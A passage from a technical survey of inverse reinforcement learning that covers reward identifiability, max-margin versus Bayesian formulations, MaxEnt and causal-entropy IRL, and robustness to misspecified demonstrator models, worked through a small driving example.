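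Kim and colleagues proved that when the demonstrator can get from any state–action pair to any other and the time limit is long enough, behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if and only if no number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. A ferry that crosses a river at every step fails this test, because all its cycles have even length. Adding 1 to every reward on one bank and subtracting $1/\gamma$ from every reward on the other changes the discounted total by the same amount for all journeys of the same length from the same start. Letting the ferry wait at a dock would fix this by adding a cycle of length 1. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who study a mouse's preferences in a maze to give it the option of staying still.

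The result depends heavily on deterministic transitions. If the next state is random whatever the action, even a very large reward in one state has no effect on behaviour, because the demonstrator can't make reaching that state more likely. Cao and colleagues give conditions that also cover random transitions, but they require a single time at which the demonstrator could be in any state. The town doesn't meet this requirement because a parked car never leaves.

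### Demonstrations in more than one environment

Potential shaping is harmless to an apprentice that acts in the same environment as the demonstrator, because it leaves the optimal actions unchanged. It can do harm if the environment changes. For example, suppose the reward adds 9 for choosing the high street at the junction and subtracts 10 for driving along it. If roadworks divert every car that makes this choice onto the ring road, the apprentice gains the 9 without losing the 10.

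Making the bonus depend on reaching the high street solves this problem. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Ng and others that potential shaping in this form preserves optimal policies whatever the transitions. But rewards that depend on the next state also allow S'-redistribution, which is worse. If the chance of a closure rises from 10% to 20%, the changes of −1 and 9, which used to average zero, now average $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 9 = 1$. Scaling these changes can give the ring road any average bonus or penalty without affecting the fit to the old data. Skalse and colleagues proved that this is possible for every state–action pair whose transitions have changed, so the old demonstrations alone do not constrain the expected rewards there.

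Demonstrations from a second environment can remove much of the ambiguity. Suppose the town replaces the second ring-road stretch with a short cut from the first stretch straight to the car park. Both routes now take equally long, so the driver's choices depend only on the rewards of the first stretch and the high street. If the share of ring-road trips rises from 60% to 80% with $\beta = 1$, the first stretch must be worth $\ln(4)/0.9 \approx 1.54$ more than the high street. Together with the earlier difference of 0.45, this implies that a step in the car park is worth about 1.21 more than a step on the second stretch, which we couldn't infer from either environment alone. If the driver always chose optimally and took the ring road in both environments, the second set of demonstrations would add only another inequality.

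Cao and colleagues proved a general version for entropy-regularized demonstrators. If two such demonstrators have the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities, their policies usually determine the reward up to a constant. The environments have to differ enough that no pair of non-constant value functions could explain the same reward change in both. When the environments barely meet this condition, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the reward. For optimal demonstrators, Cao and colleagues cite Amin and Singh's results that behavior in several well-chosen environments determines a state-only reward up to a constant and a positive scale factor.

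Some environments are much less informative than others, so adding more doesn't automatically help. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids with the same reward features in different layouts. Teaching in the first grid produces a reward that works in both. Even with unlimited feedback, teaching only in the second leaves a larger set of possible rewards, some of which fail in the first.

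### Choosing one reward from the set

When the demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous, a learner can report every reward that fits the behaviour, which recent papers call the feasible set. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) adopts this goal because finding a single feasible reward is trivial when the demonstrator is optimal, since the zero reward fits. An apprentice that recovers the feasible set still needs some way to choose a policy.

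*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) divides existing approaches into best-case, worst-case and average-case methods. In the first section's example, two drivers had both taken the ring road but wanted different routes once a bypass opened. Staying on the ring road loses 0.81 for the driver who disliked the high street, while switching to the bypass loses 0.9 for the driver who enjoyed the ring road. A best-case method plans for whichever of the two rewards it finds. A worst-case method chooses the ring road, because the largest possible loss there is 0.81 rather than 0.9. An average-case method that weights the rewards equally also chooses the ring road, although the two methods can disagree in other cases.

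Bayesian IRL is an average-case method, and Lazzati and Metelli object to its usual uniform prior. A prior uniform over rewards can favour some policies over others. Suppose every place in the town, including the bypass, has an independent reward between −1 and 1. Before any data arrive, the ring road has about a 38% chance of being the best of the three routes, while the high street and the bypass have about 31% each. The ring road's value depends on more of these random rewards, so it varies more and is more often the highest.

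Their alternative is uniform over rewards whose optimal values and gaps lie within set limits, with an adjustment for optimal demonstrators. Within the feasible set, the average reward then has a simple formula. For a Boltzmann demonstrator it is proportional to

$$\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\max}(s)}$$

which is the reward with $V = 0$ everywhere. A driver who chooses $a$ 60% of the time gets 0 for $a$ and −0.41 for $b$. For an optimal demonstrator, the average is 1 for each demonstrated action and 0 for the other actions in visited states, after rescaling. The learner can estimate both from recorded choices without solving an MDP.

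This simplicity limits how well the method generalizes. In simulations on 10 by 10 grids, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the direction of each movement action and planned with the average reward. For an optimal demonstrator, the resulting policy closely resembled one designed to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the same places as far as possible. Repeating those actions is cautious when the learner knows nothing else, but the learner can't discover that a driver likes quiet streets and so would like a quiet bypass. That requires features or some other assumption linking the rewards of different places. The prior also depends on the environment where the demonstrations took place, so it may not treat policies equally in a new one.

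Other recent methods select a different member of the set. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a normalization and uses the log-probability of each action as a representative reward. This matches the formula of Cao and colleagues with $v = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the set by assuming that the reward is sparse or low-rank (a few underlying patterns can generate it).

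Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start with several imperfect demonstrators and an upper limit on how far each falls short of optimal. Each limit defines a set of possible rewards, and the learner keeps only the rewards that lie in every set. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the remaining set, and with enough coverage the learner can recover rewards under which the truly optimal policy is optimal, even if no demonstrator was close to it. The guarantee requires the limits to be correct, since a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. Constant rewards can still remain in the set, so the method looks for a reward under which the demonstrators beat a poor baseline policy by as much as possible, much as Ng and Russell's linear program did in 2000.

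## Is max-margin learning a special case of Bayesian inference?

Max-margin learning is mostly not a special case of Bayesian inference, because the function a max-margin method maximizes mostly doesn't come from a probability model of behaviour. Two papers on Bayesian IRL argue that it is a special case. Ramachandran and Amir state that Ng and Russell's linear program returns a MAP estimate, and Choi and Kim make the same claim for five algorithms, including MMP. These claims hold up fairly well if they mean only that a max-margin method and a MAP estimate can maximize the same function, but a MAP estimate is a Bayesian answer only if that function comes from such a model.

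### Ng and Russell's program with a Laplace prior

According to Theorem 2 of the 2007 paper, Ng and Russell's algorithm is equivalent to MAP estimation with a Laplace prior when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known. The role of the prior is the easier part to show. A MAP estimate maximizes the log-likelihood plus the log of the prior, and the log of a Laplace prior is a constant minus the program's L1 penalty, $\sum_s |R(s)|/2\sigma$.

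The likelihood is harder to match, and Ramachandran and Amir omit the proof for lack of space. Their printed posterior lacks the Boltzmann denominator, so its logarithm is $\beta$ times the summed $Q^*$ of the demonstrated actions, minus the penalty. Raising the reward of any state by 1 raises this sum by at least 1. If $\beta$ exceeds $1/2\sigma$ and rewards are capped, the posterior is therefore highest when every state has the maximum reward, which would fit any behaviour. In the small town, the linear program with a small penalty instead gives 1 to both ring-road stretches and −1 to the high street and the car park, so the theorem fails for the formula as printed.

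Restoring the denominator helps, but in an odd way. With two actions, a state contributes $-\ln(1+e^{-\beta g})$ to the log-likelihood, where $g$ is the $Q^*$ of the demonstrated action minus that of the other. When $\beta g$ is small,

$$-\ln(1+e^{-\beta g}) \approx -\ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta g$$

which grows in proportion to the gap, like the linear program's objective. If the prior also excludes rewards outside the reward optimality region and above the cap, the two problems nearly coincide, with $\lambda = 1/(\beta\gamma\sigma)$. With more than two actions, the approximation contains the gaps to all the other actions instead of the gap to the next-best one. (Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) present Ng and Russell's objective in this summed form.) But a small $\beta$ describes a demonstrator who acts almost at random, and the theorem is about one who is optimal.

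At larger values of $\beta$, the MAP estimate and the linear program's solution differ, because the log-likelihood flattens once the gap is large, while the linear program keeps widening it. With $\beta = 20$ and a Laplace prior proportional to $e^{-|r|}$ on the reward in each place, the MAP estimate for the town is a reward of about 0.16 on the first ring-road stretch, an equal penalty on the high street, or any split of that amount between the two. The linear program with the corresponding $\lambda$ of 0.11 still returns rewards of 1, 1, −1 and −1.

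### Choi and Kim's five algorithms

Choi and Kim start from the observation that most IRL algorithms maximize a sum of two terms. One measures how well a reward fits the demonstrations, and the other expresses a preference among rewards. They replace the Boltzmann likelihood with

$$P(\text{data} \mid R) \propto \exp\big(\zeta f(\text{data}; R)\big)$$

where $f$ is the algorithm's own measure of fit and $\zeta$ is a scale factor. (The 2011 paper calls it $\beta$, but it isn't the rationality coefficient unless $f$ is built from $Q^*$.) The MAP estimate then maximizes $\zeta f + \ln P(R)$. A penalty on squared weights becomes a Gaussian prior, and having no penalty becomes a uniform one.

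In their table, $\hat V_E(R)$ is the demonstrator's average discounted reward under $R$, estimated from the trajectories, and $V^*(R)$ is the highest that any policy could achieve.

| Algorithm | Measure of fit $f$ | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's, from sampled trajectories | $\hat V_E(R) - V^*(R)$ | Uniform |
| MMP without its loss function | $(\hat V_E(R) - V^*(R))^q$, with $q$ = 1 or 2 | Gaussian |
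| MWAL | Smallest lead, over all features, of the optimal policy's total over the demonstrator's | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared difference between a softmax policy and the observed action frequencies | Uniform |
| MaxEnt IRL | Log-probability of the observed paths | Uniform |

MWAL is Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method, designed to outperform the demonstrator. Policy matching is Neu and Szepesvári's method. The Ng and Russell entry is their algorithm for sampled trajectories, not the linear program of Theorem 2.

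Because of the common form, one optimizer can handle every row. $V^*$ is the largest of many functions, one per policy, that are each linear in the reward, so it is convex and has a gradient except where the best policy changes. Within one reward optimality region, this gradient is the expected discounted number of visits to each state–action pair. Choi and Kim's method solves the MDP for the current reward, takes a step up the gradient of the posterior, and checks whether the new reward lies in the region of a policy it has already found. If so, it reuses that policy and its matrix inverse, which made convergence 1.5 to 4.2 times faster in their tests. The search can stop at a local maximum because the posterior may have more than one.

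With the original Boltzmann likelihood, the gradient from one observed action is

$$\beta\Big(\nabla Q^*(s,a) - \sum_{a'} P(a' \mid s, R)\,\nabla Q^*(s,a')\Big)$$

The Bayesian gradient is close to MMP's update, but it subtracts the average features of all the actions, weighted by their probability under the model, whereas MMP subtracts only the features of the strongest alternative. MMP also stops updating once the margin is met, while the Bayesian gradient shrinks without ever reaching zero.

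### What MMP loses without its loss function

The words "without its loss function" in the table remove the margin. Choi and Kim (2015), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, print the proof, in which MMP minimizes

$$\big(V^*(w) - \hat V_E(w)\big)^q + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

If the values are exact, no demonstrator can earn more than $V^*$, so neither term can be negative. Both are zero when $w = 0$, and any other weights make the second term positive. The unique MAP estimate is therefore the zero reward, whatever the demonstrator did.

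Ratliff and colleagues used the loss to rule out the zero reward. In the town, where the high street has a loss of 0.9, the full objective gives weights of about 0.35 for the ring road, −0.18 for the high street and −0.17 for parking, for any $\lambda$ below 4.9. Without the loss, all three weights are zero and both routes get the same reward. A Gaussian prior centred on a sensible guess would also avoid the zero reward, but then the guess would be keeping the weights away from zero instead of the margin.

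The Ng and Russell row has a milder version of the problem. Its prior is uniform, so with exact values every reward that makes the demonstrator optimal, including the zero reward, ties for the highest posterior.

Estimated values can break these ties, though not necessarily in a useful way. Choi and Kim's grid experiments used 50-step trajectories and a discount factor of 0.99. Under a reward of −1 everywhere, the demonstrator collects −39.5 in 50 steps, while the best policy's value over an endless run is −100. Taken literally, the measure of fit then favours a constant negative reward, unless $V^*$ is also cut off after 50 steps. The MMP row also has a sign error when $q = 2$. Squaring the negative shortfall makes it positive, so the likelihood as printed is higher for worse fits. A minus sign in front of the squared shortfall fixes this.

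MMP can still be written as a MAP estimate. If $f$ is the negative of the full hinge loss, including the margin, the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior is exactly MMP's solution. But nearly any method that minimizes a loss plus a penalty can be written this way, so we learn little about max-margin learning in particular from doing so.

### A score written as an exponential

A likelihood is a probability of the data given the reward, so for every reward it must sum to 1 over everything the demonstrator might have done. Choi and Kim's formula uses $\propto$ to leave out a normalizing factor that generally depends on the reward. The 2007 posterior has the same omission.

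In the example of the driver with two car parks, let $d$ be the extra reward of car park $a$ over car park $b$. The exponential of minus the hinge loss is $e^{-\max(0,1-d)}$ for choosing $a$ and $e^{-\max(0,1+d)}$ for choosing $b$. These add up to 0.74 at $d = 0$, 1.14 at $d = 1$ and 1.05 at $d = 2$, so they aren't probabilities and the score isn't a likelihood. Dividing by the total makes it one, but the MAP estimate is then no longer the max-margin answer. With the same penalty as before, the estimate of $d$ is 0.18 for a driver who picks $a$ on 60% of days and 0.89 for one who picks it on 90% of days, whereas the hinge loss gave 1 for both.

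Statisticians have already examined this question for support vector machines. *Comment on "Support Vector Machines with Applications"* argues that minimizing the hinge loss cannot correspond to fitting a probability model, because the loss does not distinguish between different values of the class probability. *Permuted and Augmented Stick-Breaking Bayesian Multinomial Regression* (2016) calls the exponentiated hinge loss a pseudo-likelihood because it is not normalized. *Fast Parallel SVM using Data Augmentation* (2015) uses the same term and adds that the Gaussian factor is only a "pseudo-prior". The pseudo-likelihood is still useful in both of these papers because, as Polson and Scott showed in 2011, it is a mixture of normal distributions, which makes it much easier to compute with.

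Normalizing the other rows of Choi and Kim's table gives mixed results. MaxEnt IRL needs no change, because its $f$ is already the logarithm of a probability. In the two rows that use $\hat V_E - V^*$, with $q = 1$, the term $V^*$ is the same for every path the demonstrator might have taken, so it cancels. If moves are deterministic, each path's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which is the MaxEnt model. So MMP without its loss, made into a proper likelihood, is MaxEnt IRL with a Gaussian prior. Normalizing MWAL doesn't give a sensible model of behaviour. For a given reward, its score goes up as the demonstrator's feature totals go down, so the model would predict that the demonstrator does as badly as possible. The score does make sense for MWAL's own purpose, which is to find a policy that beats the demonstrator.

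*Knowledge and Ignorance in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran, 2011) describes Bayesian IRL as inverting a generative model of decision-making. A learner without such a model can still form a distribution over rewards from a loss, a prior and a loss scale. *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* (2017) applies this approach to a support vector machine. This is probably the most defensible sense in which a max-margin method is Bayesian.

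The loss scale determines the posterior's spread, but a max-margin method doesn't specify that scale. MMP's $\lambda$ equals $1/(\zeta\sigma^2)$, so it fixes only the product of the scale and the prior variance. Suppose the driver chooses $a$ six times and $b$ four times, with $\lambda = 0.1$. A scale of 1 with a prior variance of 10 gives a posterior that peaks at $d = 1$ with a standard deviation of about 1.9. A scale of 1,000 with a prior variance of 0.01 gives the same peak but a standard deviation of about 0.01. *Statistical Inference for Bayesian Risk Minimization via Exponentially Tilted Empirical Likelihood* (2021) notes that even with the best scale, there is no reason to expect the resulting credible regions to contain the truth as often as they should.

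### Mean or MAP?

Choi and Kim's unification covers only MAP estimates, so the result is more important if the MAP estimate is also the right summary of the posterior. They argue that it is, using the five-state chain from the third section, where the demonstrator always tries to move right. The MAP estimate leads to the correct policy, but the optimal policy for the posterior mean sometimes returns to the left end.

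The example is less surprising once we work out the reward optimality region. We assume that an agent stays put when a move would take it off the end of the chain. Moving right is optimal everywhere only if the left-end reward is at most 0.258 times the right-end reward. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the region covers 13% of the possible reward pairs. Choi and Kim say that they set the prior mean to the true reward, which is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. They centre their normal distributions there, but cutting those distributions off at 0 and 1 moves the prior mean to about 0.47 and 0.54, far outside the region. The posterior mean enters the region only if the data shift it far enough from the prior mean.

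How much influence they have depends on $\beta$, which the paper doesn't give for this example. With a uniform prior and one observed action per state, the results are roughly as follows.

| $\beta$ | Mean left-end reward | Mean right-end reward | Highest left-end reward that fits | Does the mean fit the demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | No |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.16 | No |
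| 10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.18 | Yes |
| No limit | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.17 | Yes |

At $\beta = 1$, the posterior gives about even odds that at least one of the five demonstrated actions was a mistake. Under the true reward, a demonstrator with that $\beta$ would get all five right only 19% of the time. These figures support the third section's explanation that the chain is consistent with Theorem 3 because the learner allows for mistakes that this demonstrator never makes. The posterior mean is more sensitive to this mismatch than the MAP estimate is.

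With a uniform prior, the MAP estimate of the reward in the chain is 0 at the left end and 1 at the right end for every positive $\beta$. At this corner of the allowed range, every demonstrated action beats its alternative by the largest possible margin. This estimate and Ng and Russell's answer fit the demonstrations for the same reason, and both exaggerate how clear-cut the choices were.

A learner who is certain that the demonstrator is optimal can build this into the likelihood, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) does by treating every observed action as optimal. This restricts a Gaussian prior to the reward optimality region. When the whole policy is known, that region is convex, so the posterior mean can't fall outside it. The MAP estimate fails if the Gaussian is centred on zero, because its highest point in the region is then the zero reward. In the town,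 with independent standard normal priors, the MAP estimate is zero everywhere, while the posterior mean is 0.42 and 0.38 for the ring-road stretches, −0.42 for the high street and −0.38 for the car park. MMP with one weight per place gives weights in exactly the same proportions as the posterior mean. At least with a single choice, then, the max-margin answer resembles the posterior mean under a perfect demonstrator more than the MAP estimate.

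Less absolute beliefs are also possible. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) puts a prior directly on how far the demonstrated policy falls short of optimal, which its authors consider more natural. Choi and Kim (2015) estimate $\beta$ from the data along with the reward. When the demonstrators were optimal, the estimate was much higher than their default of 1, and the learned policies lost significantly less value. This supports the view that a poorly chosen $\beta$ was a large part of the problem, although they still used MAP estimates.

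Later researchers haven't settled on one summary of the posterior. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) repeats the argument against the mean, while *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) allows either estimate. For apprenticeship, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the policy with the highest expected return over the posterior, which by Theorem 3 amounts to planning with the mean. In the same paper, Bajgar and colleagues also allow a risk-averse criterion, based on the worst part of the distribution, that can't be computed from any single reward estimate.

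## What happens when the demonstrator does not behave as assumed?

Both families of methods rely on assumptions about how the demonstrator acts to infer a reward. Real demonstrators make mistakes, act on false beliefs and follow habits.

### What slack repairs

A max-margin method with strict margins cannot find a good reward if the demonstrator sometimes chooses badly. Gammelli and colleagues point out that Abbeel and Ng's weight-finding step may then return zero weights and a zero margin. MMP can still return useful weights because it uses slack variables. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the resulting reward as one under which the demonstrated behaviour has low regret. Under that reward, the behaviour beats most alternatives, and no alternative beats it by much.

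Ziebart and colleagues argue that MMP still has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. They say this happens often, either because the demonstrator is imperfect or because the planner's model leaves out something that affects the behaviour. Suppose the high street floods when it rains, so the driver takes the ring road on wet days and the high street on dry ones. If the map doesn't record the weather, the planner will choose the same route every day whatever the weights are, even though slack makes the optimization solvable.

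Slack also doesn't stop one large mistake from outweighing many good choices. Let $c$ be the cost the driver attaches to a mile of busy road. On nine trips the driver avoids one mile of it, and on the tenth the driver misses an exit and covers twelve extra miles. If each wrong route has a loss of 1 and the penalty on weights is small, MMP minimizes

$$9\max(0,\,1-c) + \max(0,\,1+12c)$$

The minimum is at $c = -1/12$, so the reward MMP learns implies that the driver slightly enjoys busy roads. The Boltzmann likelihood with $\beta = 1$ leads to the same error, with its maximum at about $c = -0.04$. In both cases the penalty for a mistake keeps growing with the size of the mistake.

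A different noise model avoids this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes one in which a person comparing options follows the Boltzmann distribution 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. With two options, even a terrible choice has a probability of at least 5%. Under this model, the ten trips are about 20 times as likely with $c = 3$ as with $c = -0.04$.

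### Label bias

Ziebart and colleagues also object that the Boltzmann likelihood of Bayesian IRL can give equally good paths different probabilities. In their example, three equally good paths lead from A to B. At A the driver either takes path 3 or takes a road that later forks into paths 1 and 2. Both actions at A have the same $Q^*$, so the likelihood gives each a probability of 50%. Paths 1 and 2 then get 25% each, because the fork divides its share equally. The return trip from B to A has different probabilities because the roads branch in a different order.

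The cause is that the Boltzmann likelihood compares each action only with other actions in the same state. Researchers on conditional random fields call this label bias. It can make the best paths less probable than a worse one. If paths 1 and 2 are each worth 0.5 more than path 3, the likelihood with $\beta = 1$ gives paths 1 and 2 a probability of 31% each, and path 3 a probability of 38%.

Label bias also distorts the inferred reward if the driver really compares whole routes. A driver who is indifferent between the three routes would take each a third of the time, and so would choose the forking road twice as often as path 3. The Boltzmann learner would then infer that the forking road's value is higher by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

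### Maximum-entropy IRL

MaxEnt IRL is Ziebart and colleagues' reply. It starts from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the demonstrator's average feature totals. Many distributions over paths meet this requirement, and some favour particular paths for no reason in the data. MaxEnt IRL picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as spread out as the requirement allows. When moves are deterministic, this distribution is

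$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $\zeta$ is a path, $f_\zeta$ lists its feature totals, $\theta$ contains the reward weights and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal rewards now have equal probabilities, so the three paths get a third each. If paths 1 and 2 are worth 0.5 more, they get 38% each and path 3 gets 23%.

The learner fits $\theta$ by maximizing the probability of the demonstrated paths. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is

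$$\tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

which is the demonstrator's average feature totals minus the model's. In the small town, suppose the driver takes the ring road on 60% of days. With zero weights the model predicts 50%, so the gradient is a tenth of the difference between the two routes' features, or $(0.171, -0.09, -0.081)$ for ring road, high street and parking. It reaches zero when the ring road scores $\ln 1.5$ more than the high street. The feature totals then match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies without the learner having to mix several policies.

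Listing every path would take far too long on a real map, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the possible end states, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all paths from each state. The ratios of these sums give the action probabilities. A forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each state, which is enough to compute the gradient. They also state that the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while for the techniques behind margin-based and action-based methods it grows linearly.

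Whether label bias is an error depends on the driver. Someone who decides junction by junction may take path 3 50% of the time and paths 1 and 2 25% each, even though all three are equally good. MaxEnt IRL would then wrongly infer that path 3 is worth 0.69 more than the others. The path model is also sensitive to how the map divides routes. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small square they follow, most people would call them one route, but the model treats them as two and gives them two thirds of the probability. Ziebart and colleagues' best evidence for the path model is that it predicted real taxi routes better than the action-based model and MMP did.

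### When moves have random outcomes

When actions have uncertain results, Ziebart and colleagues multiply each path's weight by the probability of its transitions. They present this as an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how it can fail, using an example with a safe route and a short cut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a very bad state.

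Suppose the safe route is worth 0, and the short cut is equally likely to work, which is worth 2, or fail, which is worth −100. The three paths have weights of 1, $\tfrac12 e^2 \approx 3.7$ and almost 0. The model therefore predicts that the driver takes the short cut 79% of the time, although its expected value is −49. It treats the lucky outcome as something the driver can choose, with only $\ln 2$ subtracted from its reward. A learner that used this model on a careful driver would have to conclude that the driver didn't value the time saved.

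Maximum causal entropy IRL fixes this by counting only the randomness in the demonstrator's actions, given what the demonstrator knows when choosing them. The entropy of whole paths also includes the randomness of the environment, so maximizing it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. The causal version leads to a recursion that Gleave and Toyer call soft value iteration:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$$

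The expectation averages over outcomes before the driver chooses, so the short cut gets its true value of −49 and a negligible probability. With deterministic moves, the model is the same as MaxEnt IRL. The recursion also shows how the path model avoids label bias. If two paths worth $R$ lie beyond a fork, the fork's soft value is $\ln(2e^R) = R + 0.69$, so the driver is twice as likely to take the road to it as a single path worth $R$.

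This bonus for having more options can make a worse action more likely than the best one. If paths 1 and 2 are each worth 0.5 less than path 3, a driver following the soft model still heads towards the fork 55% of the time. A Boltzmann learner watching that driver would infer that the fork leads to the better route. Using one model to interpret behaviour produced by the other can therefore reverse the inferred ranking of routes, even though the two models have similar formulas.

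### The wrong rationality coefficient

A learner with the right form of likelihood can still have the wrong $\beta$. Suppose that, for the driver choosing between two car parks, $a$ is worth 1 more than $b$ and the true $\beta$ is 2.2, so the driver picks $a$ about 90% of the time. Before seeing any choices, the learner considers differences of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally likely. It then sees nine choices of $a$ and one of $b$.

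| Assumed $\beta$ | Below 0 | 0 | 1 (true) | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 2.2 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

When the assumed $\beta$ is too low, the learner exaggerates the preference but gets its direction right. When the assumed $\beta$ is 10, the learner is 96% sure that a driver who chose $a$ nine times out of ten has no preference. The single choice of $b$ causes this, because a demonstrator with $\beta = 10$ and a real preference would almost never make that mistake. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves more generally that, after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. It recommends a low value as the cautious choice, since under a uniform prior this does no harm even if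 the person is perfectly rational. In its simulations with Boltzmann-rational feedback, fitting $\beta$ gave better results than a default of 1, especially when the simulated people were noisy.

With unlimited data, however, a wrong $\beta$ can be harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the learned reward then still ranks all policies in the right order. In the example, a learner that assumed $\beta = 10$ would infer a difference of 0.22 instead of 1 if the five candidates allowed it. So the damage comes from small datasets, and from priors and short lists of candidates that fix the scale of the reward.

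The theorem also requires a single $\beta$ for all of the demonstrator's choices. A driver who is careful at one junction and rushed at another will appear to care more about the first. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets $\beta$ vary with the expected reliability of each judgement, which amounts to giving unreliable judgements less weight. This requires outside information about reliability.

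### Errors that don't average out

More data makes random mistakes easier to recognize, but not systematic errors. Suppose a driver considers only the next stretch of road. The first stretch of ring road is worth 0.5, the high street 0, the second stretch of ring road −3 and the car park 1. Comparing only 0.5 with 0, the driver takes the ring road every day, despite regretting it each time.

A Boltzmann learner with $\beta = 1$ assumes that the driver has looked ahead all the way to the car park. It gives each ring-road trip a probability of 0.06 under the true reward and 0.71 under the "likes the ring road" reward from the third section. If it assigns the two rewards equal prior probability, after ten trips it favours the wrong one by more than 70 billion to one. MMP also scores the ring road above the high street, so it too infers that the driver likes the ring road.

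*Human irrationality* (2021) measured the effect of this kind of error in simulation, using random MDPs and a driving environment. It compared learners given the correct model of the simulated person's irrationality with learners that always assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 10$. Using the wrong model did far more harm than the irrationality itself. With the correct model, irrational behaviour sometimes revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did. However, the correct model included the exact type and degree of irrationality, which nobody knows for a real person.

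### How much error the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate asked which demonstrators each model can describe wrongly and still yield an acceptable reward, given unlimited data. Under one standard, the learned reward must have the same optimal policies as the true reward. Under the other, it must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

| Model the learner assumes | Keeps the optimal policies if the demonstrator | Keeps the full ranking if the demonstrator |
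|---|---|---|
| Optimal | is exactly as assumed | (fails even then) |
| Boltzmann | takes the best actions most often, and every action sometimes | is Boltzmann with any $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | meets a condition with no simple description | follows the same model with any entropy weight |

The Boltzmann model does well by the first standard, because a driver can deviate from it in almost any way as long as the best route stays the most common choice at each junction. The short-sighted driver fails this condition, and so can the maximum-causal-entropy driver. The optimality model tolerates no error, which counts against Ng and Russell's linear program, since it assumes optimality. MMP with slack isn't any of these models, so the theorems don't apply to it.

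None of the models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a small error in either would still give similar optimal policies, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1, for opposite rankings. Even a tiny error in the discount factor can put the learned reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true reward, and at 0.5 the two are nearly unrelated.

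Suppose the driver's discount factor is 0.9 but the learner assumes 0.91. Through potential shaping, the learner can add a bonus of 910 for turning onto the high street and a penalty of 1,000 for driving along it one step later. These cancel at a discount factor of 0.91, so the fit to the data doesn't change. At 0.9, the penalty is worth only 900 at the junction, so the learned reward favours the high street by 10. Larger bonuses and penalties would produce a larger error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that these results are likely to apply to most models of behaviour, since most are unaffected by potential shaping or S'-redistribution.

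The 2024 paper also proves that for any continuous model, including Boltzmann, arbitrarily small changes in the observed behaviour can correspond to very different rewards. This is less serious than it sounds, because the measure of distance between rewards doesn't depend on the size of a preference. A driver who values car park $a$ at 0.01 more than $b$ chooses $a$ 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference chooses $a$ 49.75% of the time. The measure puts these two rewards at the maximum distance, although either driver would lose only 0.01 by parking in the wrong place.

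All of these are worst-case results. A prior that makes rewards of 1,000 very improbable would rule out the example with the discount factor. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards, or replacing the worst case with a probabilistic standard, might remove some of the negative results, but they add that a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. They recommend using IRL cautiously to infer preferences and checking the rewards it learns.

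### Can behaviour separate preferences from irrationality?

The natural response to a wrong model of the demonstrator is to learn the model from the data too. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can't support this. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy and so includes all the person's biases. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. An observer who sees the driver take the ring road every day could conclude that

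- the driver likes the ring road and plans well,
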